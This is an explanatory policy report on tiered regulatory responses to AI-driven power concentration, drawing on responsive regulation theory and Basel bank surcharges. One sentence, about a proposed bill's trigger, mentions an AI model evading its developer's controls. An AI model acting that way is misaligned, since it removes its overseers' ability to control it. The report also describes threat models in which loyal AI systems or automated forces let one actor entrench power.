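# Graduated responses to AI power concentration: matching tiers of intervention to indicator levels

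## What a graduated response ladder is and what it would respond to

A graduated response ladder is a series of increasingly strict regulatory responses that lawmakers set in advance and tie to measured levels of a problem. When the measurement passes a given threshold, the next response applies. Bank supervisors already do something similar by requiring larger and more interconnected banks to hold more capital. Applied to artificial intelligence, the ladder would respond to power concentration, in which one actor or a small group can get what it wants even when most others resist. The responses would range from requiring a company to publish figures and admit auditors to breaking it up.

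### What counts as power concentration

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts this definition to AI. It counts a case as extreme only if AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

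A company could meet all three conditions. It might acquire power by making its systems available to everyone while capturing almost all of the economic benefit. It would disempower governments and industries if they came to depend on its computing capacity and models and it used that dependence to dictate terms and resist regulation. Entrenchment could begin inside the firm. A chief executive today needs a board and senior staff to carry out decisions, but if loyal AI systems did that work, few people could refuse.

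A government starts from a security apparatus that it already owns, and can combine it with AI to repress its citizens. If AI systems also run much of the administration and law enforcement, whoever has privileged access to them may overwhelm the institutions that normally restrain abuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe how such a regime could then make itself permanent. Even dictators now rely on supporters who can desert them, and an automated army and police force that follows orders with total loyalty would end that reliance. (A ladder for state holders of AI power needs executors outside the government concerned.)

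According to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some specialists worry most about people who deliberately seek power, whether the head of an AI laboratory or a head of state, while others worry most about concentration that nobody intends. A response ladder does not have to settle this disagreement, because its responses depend on how much power an actor holds rather than on what the actor intends. But the responses have to begin while power is still accumulating, because once a majority has lost its say, the body responsible for imposing the next one may be too weak to do so.

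### The parts of a ladder

Suppose regulators track each firm's share of the world's AI computing capacity. That share is the indicator, a measured quantity used as a sign of concentration. The threshold is the value the regulators choose, say 20 per cent, at which one level ends and the next begins. The trigger is the rule for what happens when a firm crosses the threshold, and an automatic trigger takes effect without an official's decision. The tier is the package of duties or remedies that then applies. The executor is the body that carries out the tier, which may be the firm itself, an auditor, an agency, a court or a legislature.

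The 20 per cent threshold is invented, but it is close enough to present conditions to show how much the choice of threshold matters. Stead and Hobbs put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two thirds of global AI computing capacity. At least one of the three must therefore hold more than 22 per cent, which would put it over the threshold from the first day.

The example also measures a firm rather than a model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for that choice on safety grounds, saying that rules about a model's properties belong inside a wider regime that covers all the developer's activities, including how it guards algorithmic secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders. The case is even stronger for power concentration, since a company can own a dominant share of the chips without training the largest model.

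The tiers run from lightest to heaviest:

| Tier | What applies | What changes for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure and audits | Outsiders can see what it holds and check its figures |
| 2 | Mandatory review | It needs clearance before certain deals or releases |
| 3 | Access obligations | Others, including rivals, may use a facility, data set or interface on stated terms |
| 4 | Structural remedies | It must separate or sell parts of what it owns |

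The order is partly practical, because an agency can hardly judge a merger or set fair terms for data centre access without the figures that the first tier produces.

### Why not a single switch

Much of the reasoning behind graduated responses comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book about how agencies get businesses to obey rules. Its central device is the enforcement pyramid. In the book's example, an agency starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, civil fines, prosecution, shutting the plant or suspending its licence, and finally revoking the licence permanently. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. The agency moves up when a firm keeps refusing to comply and back down when the firm reforms.

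An agency whose only sanction is drastic has less power than it appears to. If it can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, it will almost never do so, and the station can work that out. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a statute that covers five offences of rising seriousness but provides only two penalties, suited to the third and fourth. The first two offences go unpunished because either penalty would be excessive, and the fifth is punished too lightly. Ayres and Braithwaite would add at least three more sanctions, so that the agency could respond in proportion each time the firm escalates.

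Relying only on break-up to address AI power would have the same defect. An agency is unlikely to split a company over a modest lead in computing capacity, so the lead would grow until splitting the company had become far more disruptive. Bargaining makes this worse. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a rational firm delays compliance, even when complying would be worthwhile, because it can negotiate something cheaper later. A firm has less reason to delay if everyone knows in advance that delay will bring a heavier response.

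The gentler measures also cost less. An inspectorate that prosecutes by habit spends its budget on litigation and has little left for inspections. But the gentler measures seem to depend on the threat of harsher ones. Chester Bowles estimated from his experience with American price control in the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably comply as long as the threat to the evaders was credible.

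The evidence for the scheme is suggestive rather than strong. Ayres and Braithwaite use a classification of 96 Australian agencies, which identified a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever exercised. This fits the theory, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the rest. *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on Braithwaite's website, lists more recent studies that he counts as evidence of effectiveness, including a systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime, though he has a stake in the theory.

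With AI there is a further reason to begin early, which is that a lead may widen by itself. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from a careers non-profit, judges AI-enabled concentration likely to be self-reinforcing, because those who hold power will use their AI advantage to secure it. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a toy calculation in which no such scheming is necessary. Let every economy grow as e^(t²), and let the leader stand one unit of time ahead of the rest on the same curve. The ratio between leader and follower is then

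e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. The leader has no better recipe for growth. It only started sooner. Under ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the same head start would leave the ratio at about 2.7 indefinitely, so the result depends on growth that itself keeps accelerating, and for whole economies that is still a forecast. A first tier of disclosure suits this kind of uncertainty. If the forecast turns out wrong, some firms will have filed reports that nobody needed.

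*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and the balance of power in society, argues that no single lever rebalances power and that comprehensive regulation written in advance may prove brittle and fail as the system adapts around it. A graduated response ladder addresses the first objection by combining several levers. The second still applies, and it is a reason to set a fixed procedure for revising thresholds as well as the thresholds themselves.

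### Escalating on power, not on misconduct

The enforcement pyramid escalates when a firm refuses to comply, whereas the ladder here escalates when a firm becomes large or powerful, which it can do without any wrongdoing. Ayres and Braithwaite do want regulation to respond to an industry's structure as well as its conduct, and one chapter of their book proposes regulating only one firm, or a few, in a market. But their pyramid is designed to deal with behaviour, and some of its logic does not apply to a ladder based on size or power.

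A firm can stay at the bottom of the pyramid by obeying the rules, but on a ladder keyed to power it can obey every rule and still rise simply because customers prefer its product. It comes down only by shrinking or by sharing its power. Forgiveness, which is central to the pyramid, therefore has almost no role in the ladder. In fieldwork on nursing homes and mines, Braithwaite found that managers who thought of themselves as responsible resented inspectors who treated them as suspects. The book warns that a mostly punitive approach breeds organised resistance. Presenting the ladder's higher tiers as punishment would invite the same reaction from firms that had done nothing wrong.

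A workable design therefore needs two separate scales. The first assigns a firm to a tier based on its position. The second is an ordinary pyramid of warnings and fines, which can deal with breaches of that tier's duties, such as hiding computing capacity from the auditors.

The main objection is that the ladder would penalize companies for succeeding. A company that wins its market with a better model would face audits, then reviews, then a duty to serve its rivals. Investors might put less money into the kind of research that produced the model. A firm near a threshold might limit its growth, or move capacity into affiliates, to stay under it.

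Defenders reply that a company's position can create duties without implying blame. A water utility has to serve every household on regulated terms because the households cannot go elsewhere, and nobody considers this a penalty. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, made a related comparison in support of a bill to license AI companies. She said that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators all meet public terms before they do business, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Her examples fit less well than the water company, since the danger of drugs means that even a small drug maker needs approval.

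The reply is persuasive for disclosure and review, reasonably persuasive for access, and weaker for structural remedies. Under the classic bargain, a utility keeps its monopoly and regulators control its terms, so the analogy gives no reason to take property from a company that has broken no rule. Doing so would need a separate justification, most plausibly evidence that the lower tiers had failed to contain the firm's power.

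Tying escalation to a company's power creates another difficulty, because the ladder could call for its heaviest tier just when whoever must carry it out is weakest relative to the company. Braithwaite notes that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, and he developed a version of the pyramid in which the state enlists a network of other parties to help. An AI company that outgrew its regulators could put a rich country in a similar position.

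### What already exists in law and in proposals

As of late 2026, no law or official proposal appears to tie a full response ladder to indicators of AI power. Only separate pieces exist, and most of them respond to something other than power. The EU's Digital Markets Act does impose stricter rules on firms because of their position, but it does so in a single step, gatekeeper designation, rather than in tiers.

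*The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House bill, identifies frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would place its heaviest obligations on organisations with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Both figures measure size and could serve as thresholds in a ladder, but these texts use them to decide who owes safety duties. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill, is worded more in terms of power, with an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", but a tax is only one instrument. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter bill, which Khan supported, would cover every AI company regardless of size and revoke charters only for egregious conduct.

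Other proposals base intervention on harm. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), which cites Politico's reporting. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A company could come to dominate the industry without approaching that threshold. Some rules already in force are graduated by the severity of an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that California's S.B. 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models vary their reporting deadlines this way. *Mapping AI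 Policy* (2026) also leaves concentration of power out of its six categories of harm that legislation addresses, listing it instead as a side effect for drafters to consider.

Researchers have gone further than legislators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a regulator whose responses form a ladder, with the rate of incidents as the indicator. The low, medium and high responses begin when that rate reaches 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25.

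The fullest design is also academic. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts post-2008 bank regulation to the AI systems that laboratories use internally. One of its indicators multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. Higher scores bring stronger controls, and a separate class of "systemically important" laboratories faces stricter requirements throughout. When a public index shows capabilities surging across the sector, the coordinating body remains free to decide what to do but must explain its decision. Mehta proposes the scheme as a voluntary pilot and concedes that the two US agencies he has in mind have no mandate to enforce it.

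He counts compute concentration among the grounds for calling a laboratory systemically important, so his scheme comes close to measuring power. But it is meant to deal with a laboratory failing or being compromised. A model that reliably obeyed one dominant firm would do well on his robustness score, although that obedience is part of the danger of power concentration. His controls, which are network isolation, limits on tools, slower deployment and more audits, also address failure and compromise. None of them opens a firm's facilities to rivals or separates its businesses.

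## Choosing indicators and setting the levels

Most figures a regulator could collect about an AI company describe what it owns or earns, which is not quite the same as its power. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues take this distinction from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who called resources such as money and data the bases of power and regarded them as inert until someone uses them. To judge a company's power over a ministry, a regulator would also have to know what the company can do with those resources, which of the ministry's decisions it can affect, and what the ministry would lose by refusing the company.

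### What to count

The table lists five candidate indicators. The first two measure bases of power, and the other three come closer to measuring how hard it would be to refuse the company or catch up with it.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How a firm could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing capacity | The firm, its landlords and its chip suppliers | Rent capacity instead of owning it, or hold it through affiliates |
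| Share of AI revenue | The firm and its auditors | Bundle AI into another product and book the income there |
| Users and business customers | The firm, or nobody if the model is open | Choose a narrow definition of an active user, or sell through resellers |
| Governments' dependence on one supplier | Procurement offices, in scattered contracts | Sell through contractors, so that its name does not appear |
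| Gap between internal and released models | The developer alone | Put off testing the internal model |

Computing capacity is probably the easiest indicator to check, because an auditor can compare the firm's figures with those of chip makers and data centre operators. Deciding which firm the capacity belongs to is harder, because a cloud company may own a data centre where a rival laboratory trains its models. The owner could end the laboratory's access when the contract expires, but until then the laboratory decides what the chips do. A regulator therefore needs to know both how much capacity each firm owns and how much it controls through contracts.

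Revenue figures are usually audited, but they can still mislead. A company that adds an AI assistant to its office software at no extra charge may report almost no AI revenue from a product that millions of people use.

User numbers have different weaknesses. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that developers may not know how widely people use their models, especially open ones that anyone can download. Even an accurate count is a poor measure of dependence. Someone who switches between three chatbots depends on none of them, but a business that has built its ordering system around one model cannot quickly switch to another. The number of business customers is therefore the better indicator, although there are far fewer of them.

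A regulator could measure a government's dependence on an AI supplier by asking each agency which of its functions would stop if that supplier withdrew. The supplier cannot easily distort the answer, but the agency may not know it, because contractors often build AI into their products.

The gap between internal and released models matters because a developer can use its best system before anyone else has anything comparable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The gap is also the easiest indicator to game. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties in a model trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. Developers would have the same reason not to look for a large internal lead if that were a trigger.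 Until outside evaluators test internal models on fixed dates, the gap should be audited but not used as a trigger.

Whatever the indicator, a firm should not determine its own tier. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them may lead to widespread "null compliance".

### Summarising shares, and measuring power directly

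The usual summary of market shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares. For four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, it comes to

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader here has 40 per cent of the market but contributes more than half of the score. A merger between firms with shares a and b adds 2ab to the index, so a merger of the two smallest firms here would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

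But the index describes a whole market, and a regulator has to place individual firms on the ladder. If one firm has 50 per cent of a market and fifty others have 1 per cent each, the index is only 2,550, although the leader is larger than in the first market and has no large rival. A regulator can use the index to decide which markets to watch, but needs each firm's own share to assign tiers.

Kim and colleagues propose an AI Power Disparity Index, which would do for power what the Herfindahl-Hirschman index does for market shares. It compares actors in pairs. For each pair, it would record the first actor's bases of power, its means of using them, the parts of the second actor's behaviour it can affect, how much it can change the likelihood of each action, and the costs to both sides. The initial list of actors has four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government.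 The results would appear as a profile of each actor, a set of scores for each pair and a written report. Kim and colleagues reject a single absolute figure for a company's power because power is a relation, and a company may have much more of it over a university than over a government.

Nobody has yet measured anything with the index. The paper covers only the theory, which is the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on composite indicators. It leaves the choice of indicators and data to a Delphi panel, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds until the results settle. Even a finished index would need adapting for a ladder of interventions, because the present design groups together companies that the ladder has to distinguish and sets no value at which a disparity becomes excessive.

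### Model, service or firm

Existing AI rules often apply to models and set their thresholds by the computation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose paper for the Carnegie Endowment made the safety case for regulating whole developers, think this measure is losing its value. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it uses more computation on each question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month.

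It is also unclear which computation to count. Developers use computation to generate artificial training data, restart failed training runs, and try techniques that turn out not to work. Future models may keep learning after release, so that their training never fully ends. Each case needs a rule, and a developer near the threshold will prefer a rule that keeps it below the threshold.

Models change too quickly to be a good basis for graduated responses to power concentration. A company can replace its best model next month and keep the same chips, customers and government contracts.

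A service, such as a chatbot or a cloud platform, is a more stable unit, and the EU's Digital Markets Act counts users service by service. This works well when people depend on one identifiable product, but it can miss a company with a moderate share of chips, cloud computing, models and assistants, which might stay under the threshold for every service and still be very hard to avoid. The whole firm is therefore the best unit for assigning a tier, even if some duties apply only to particular services.

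Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also consider counting only spending on computing, and a hybrid that would require both a given amount of spending and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They expect triggers of this kind to need less frequent revision, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models and legislators can follow spending more easily than engineering.

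However, a fixed sum measures size, not concentration. If ten companies each spent $2 billion, all ten would cross the threshold even if none were dominant. In a ladder, a spending threshold could exclude small companies at the outset, but the tiers should depend mainly on shares and dependence.

A company could try to evade a firm-based trigger by dividing itself on paper. If the company with 40 per cent in the example above booked its business through two affiliates with 20 per cent each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall from 3,000 to 2,200 with no change in control. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. They add that with so few developers at the frontier, the split would be easy to notice.

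They have no good answer to another objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. This is a serious gap in a safety law, but it matters less for power concentration, because a small developer is not dominant even if its model could help someone build a weapon.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a developer. Such thresholds could miss a small organisation that builds a hugely influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and by headcount even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small. They could also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. These criticisms apply to customary measures of business size, and counting only AI spending, AI revenue and AI computing capacity meets much of them. But any rule that uses spending as its sole entry test could still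 miss a company like DeepSeek. A company that gains many business customers while spending little should therefore be able to enter the ladder on the basis of its customer numbers.

### Where to put the thresholds

There is little agreement on how to justify a particular threshold value. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, most of them members of the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in the autumn of 2024. Participants rated 98 statements about thresholds for the risks that AI systems pose, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The mean scores below are the most relevant to designing a ladder.

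| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether systems exceed them | 1.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
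| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The concern about verification and conflicts of interest applies to market power too, since a company has as much reason to understate its market power as its risks. Participants also agreed (mean 1.20) that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

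Schuett and colleagues attribute the neutral score for a strict decision rule mainly to unreliable methods of estimating risk. A share of computing capacity is much easier to establish than the probability of a catastrophe, so the score may not count against automatic triggers based on such a share. Schuett and colleagues never asked respondents directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they are. Respondents from the private sector also differed from the rest on some points, such as using training compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, which they tended to reject (−0.17) and everyone else tended to favour (0.79).

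Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose, then asking when the quantity it uses becomes known, how hard that quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Timing matters a great deal for indicators of power, because a regulator can see computing capacity while a company is still building it, but can count dependent customers only once they depend on the company. This favours using capacity as an early indicator for the lower tiers and evidence of dependence for the higher ones.

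They also recommend a procedure for replacing the metric itself as well as updating its value. SB 1047 shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. Critics expected falling computing costs to push a growing number of ordinary models above 10^26 operations, so legislators added the condition that training must have cost at least $100 million. A threshold expressed as a share becomes outdated more slowly, because the total grows along with each firm's part of it. What counts toward the total still needs regular review, particularly when new kinds of chip appear.

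### Combining several indicators

Suppose a regulator scores a company, Firm A, from 0 to 100 on all five indicators, with the threshold at 50 for each. Firm A scores 90 for computing capacity, 40 for revenue, 30 for users and business customers, and 20 each for government dependence and its internal lead.

Firm A's average score is 200 / 5 = 40, which is too low to trigger a response under an averaging rule. The firm may control most of the chips its rivals need, but its modest scores on the other indicators pull the average down. If any one indicator is enough to trigger a response, the score of 90 puts Firm A over the threshold immediately.

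Now suppose that Firm A sells many of its data centres and its computing score drops to 40. It should no longer trigger anything. But measurements contain errors, and if each of the five has a 5 per cent chance of coming out above 50 by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

If the errors are independent, the any-one rule would wrongly flag Firm A in nearly a quarter of assessments. The averaging rule would hardly ever do so, because Firm A's average is now 30 and the errors would have to add a total of 100 points to raise it to 50.

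A rule that requires two indicators above 50 cuts false alarms to about 2 per cent, but it would have missed Firm A before the sale. The regulator could fix that by also acting on any single score above 80. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise allow triggers that join conditions with "and" or "or".

The right rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A false alarm at the disclosure tier does little harm, so any one indicator can be enough there. An access obligation or a forced sale does far more damage if the measurement is wrong, so it should require support from several indicators. These should be reasonably independent, since high computing capacity and high revenue may be two signs of the same success. Bank regulators use a weighted average, as the next section explains, but their indicators all concern the damage that one bank's failure would do. Kim and colleagues doubt that the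 different dimensions of power are always comparable enough to be added together.

### Requiring a level to last

More frequent assessment makes false alarms more likely. If the regulator checked Firm A every quarter under the any-one rule, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 64 per cent. Requiring the same indicator to stay above the threshold for two quarters running would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 1 per cent for any given pair of quarters. The calculation assumes that errors are independent from one quarter to the next, and a second reading would not correct a method that is wrong in the same direction every time.

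Requiring an indicator to persist also prevents regulators from acting on leads that are real but brief. Public rankings make it easy to identify the developer with the most capable model, but that position can change hands quickly. On the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many test results, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, through June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, so a trigger tied to first place would have switched to a different model before an agency could hold a hearing.

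Some of those changes were too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. A later table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. The index itself also changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index now includes seven more benchmarks.

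The 17 changes were between models, but a ladder would track firms. On Epoch's later scores, OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5 in August 2025, lost it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, regained it about three weeks later and still held it narrowly in June 2026. Epoch AI also finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Rapid turnover among models is therefore a reason not to act on a momentary lead, but it is weak evidence that power is dispersed.

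OpenAI's three-week interruption also shows why a persistence rule should tolerate brief dips. If the rule required an unbroken year, one dip would restart the count, and a company could arrange one. It would be better to require, for example, that ten out of twelve monthly readings meet the threshold. The period can be shorter for disclosure, where speed matters more than certainty, and longer for remedies that are hard to undo.

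The threshold for leaving a tier needs to be lower than the threshold for entering it. If both were 20 per cent of computing capacity, a firm whose share moved between 19 and 21 per cent every few months would keep gaining and losing its duties, and rivals would be unlikely to build products on access that might soon lapse. With entry at 20 per cent and exit at 15, the firm would stay in the tier until its share had clearly fallen. The drawback is that a firm whose share settled at 17 per cent could remain in the tier indefinitely, even though a newcomer of the same size would not enter it. Letting firms request a review after, say, two years would limit that unfairness.

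## Scoring firms by systemic importance, as bank regulators do

Bank regulators already increase a firm's obligations as its score for systemic importance rises. The score comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards. A bank that scores highly enough becomes a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, and must hold a capital surcharge. This is extra shareholders' money that absorbs the bank's losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. The surcharge depends on the bank's position in the financial system, so it applies even if the bank has done nothing wrong.

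### How a bank gets its score

*Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook, sets out the method. The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Five categories each make up 20 per cent of the score.

| Category | Indicators, with their weight in the total score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims on other countries (10%), liabilities to them (10%) |
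| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms, liabilities to them, securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets without an observable market price, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample made up mainly of the 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000 to express the share in basis points. A bank with 3 per cent of the sample's exposures therefore scores 300 for size. Supervisors average the indicators within each category, using the weights above, and then average the five category scores. A bank with category scores of 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 has an overall score of 1,000 / 5 = 200.

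Any bank that scores 130 points or more is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB). Scores from 130 up are divided into buckets 100 points wide, each with its own surcharge, set as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (the bank's assets adjusted for how risky they are). The Basel Committee publishes the thresholds, which date from the end of 2012, on its web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The right-hand column below shows the 25 November 2026 list from the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis.

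| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including BNP Paribas and HSBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including MUFG and Deutsche Bank |

The same 29 banks were on the list a year earlier, and only two changed buckets, as Gandel (2026) reported for Reuters. BNP Paribas's surcharge rose from 1.5 to 2 per cent, and MUFG's fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent. The Federal Reserve sets American banks' surcharges under its own version of the rules, so the list does not determine how much capital they must hold.

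Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty to discourage further growth, according to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point per bucket up to the fourth and then by a full point. If a bank outgrows the existing buckets, the Basel Committee adds more above them, so no bank can become too large for further growth to raise its surcharge. The empty bucket is consistent with deterrence, but the list alone cannot show whether the surcharge has kept banks out of it.

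In 2013 the Committee found that the substitutability category, which measures how hard a bank would be to replace, had a greater effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. It therefore capped the category score at 500 points, so the category can add at most 100 points to a bank's total. A bank that handled every payment and held every client's securities in the sample, but did nothing else, would score 100 and fall below the cutoff.

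In January 2021 the rulebook still included a commitment to look for a better measure, so that the cap could be removed at the next three-yearly review. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021), which revised the rulebook that November, keeps the cap, no longer mentions removing it, and replaces the three-yearly review with regular monitoring. An AI ladder should keep a fixed review date, since a regulator with no deadline can easily leave an awkward measure in place.

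Supervisors may override a bank's calculated score, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. To guard against national favouritism, the rules require a home supervisor to make a stronger case for lowering its own bank's requirement than for raising it, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. This safeguard would be worth copying for AI, because a government may not want to burden a company it regards as a national champion.

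The timetable would carry over less well. BNP Paribas's new surcharge is based on data from the end of 2025 and applies from 1 January 2028, whereas a reduction can take effect at once unless the national authority delays it. Banks need time to raise capital, but an AI company does not need two years to start filing reports, and its position could be quite different by then.

BNP Paribas is also subject to a second ladder, a domestic surcharge set by French regulators that will reach 2 per cent on the same day. Only the higher of the two surcharges applies, so the bank's move up the global list adds nothing to that requirement. The move should still raise a separate minimum, the ratio of capital to total exposures, from 3.85 to 4.10 per cent, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026). An AI company subject to both a national and an international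 ladder would need a similar rule about which one prevails.

### How banks responded

Most of a bank's score depends on its balance sheet on the last day of its financial year. Moving from 229 to 230 points raises its capital requirement by 0.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, or €5 billion for a bank with €1 trillion of such assets. A bank near a threshold can therefore avoid the higher requirement by shrinking its balance sheet in December and expanding it again in January, which regulators call window dressing.

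A dip in December does not prove that the surcharge caused it, because business slows over the holidays and several other rules also use year-end figures. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, separated these causes with confidential quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to mid-2022. Their measure adds the fall in the fourth quarter to the rebound in the first quarter of the next year, and divides the sum by the average of the two surrounding quarters:

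[(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] / [½ × (Q3 + Q1)] × 100.

A bank whose derivatives fall from 100 to 80 and then return to 100 scores 40.

Naylor and colleagues then compared banks close to a threshold, which had most to gain from a small reduction, with banks further away. The two groups had behaved broadly similarly before the surcharges began to take effect in 2016. Afterwards, the banks close to a threshold cut their derivatives at year-end significantly more than the others. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes seasonal effects that affect both groups alike.

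The surcharge accounted for a year-end fall of about €30 trillion in the face value of privately traded derivatives, or about 5 per cent of the world total and half the usual December fall. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), a later summary by the same authors, gives a range of 3 to 5 per cent. They also found a similar but less reliable pattern in repos, which are short-term loans secured on securities.

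These derivatives make up one-fifteenth of the score. Five per cent of the world total is roughly 500 basis points of that indicator, so the contraction lowered the participating banks' combined scores by about 500 / 15 ≈ 33 points. Banks were willing to disrupt a very large market to lower their scores by a few points each.

Banks just below a threshold made the largest cuts. Banks just above one cut less, possibly because they expected supervisors to use their judgement to move them back up. Naylor and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Garcia and colleagues, which compared EU banks' year-end scores with estimates from neighbouring quarters. It found that the year-end dip lowered requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them avoided designation altogether.

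The large American banks dispute the scale of the problem. Their lobby group, the Financial Services Forum (2024), objected that the evidence concerned one of 13 indicators and three of the six years from 2016 to 2021. Its *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* examined American data for 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case of systematic window dressing by its members. The objection about indicators is weak, because Naylor and colleagues examined only derivatives and repos, which they chose as the activities most open to manipulation. The objection about years is stronger, since a bank's incentive to reduce its score should return every December.

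Measuring throughout the year would remove most of the benefit banks get from shrinking at year-end. In March 2024 the Basel Committee consulted on replacing year-end figures with averages, preferably of daily values, but the 2026 list still uses the method the Committee adopted in 2018. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, would require American banks to report averages of daily or monthly values. It would also narrow the bands, so that the surcharge moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, as Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* explains. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, crossing a threshold would raise its capital requirement by $1 billion instead of $5 billion.

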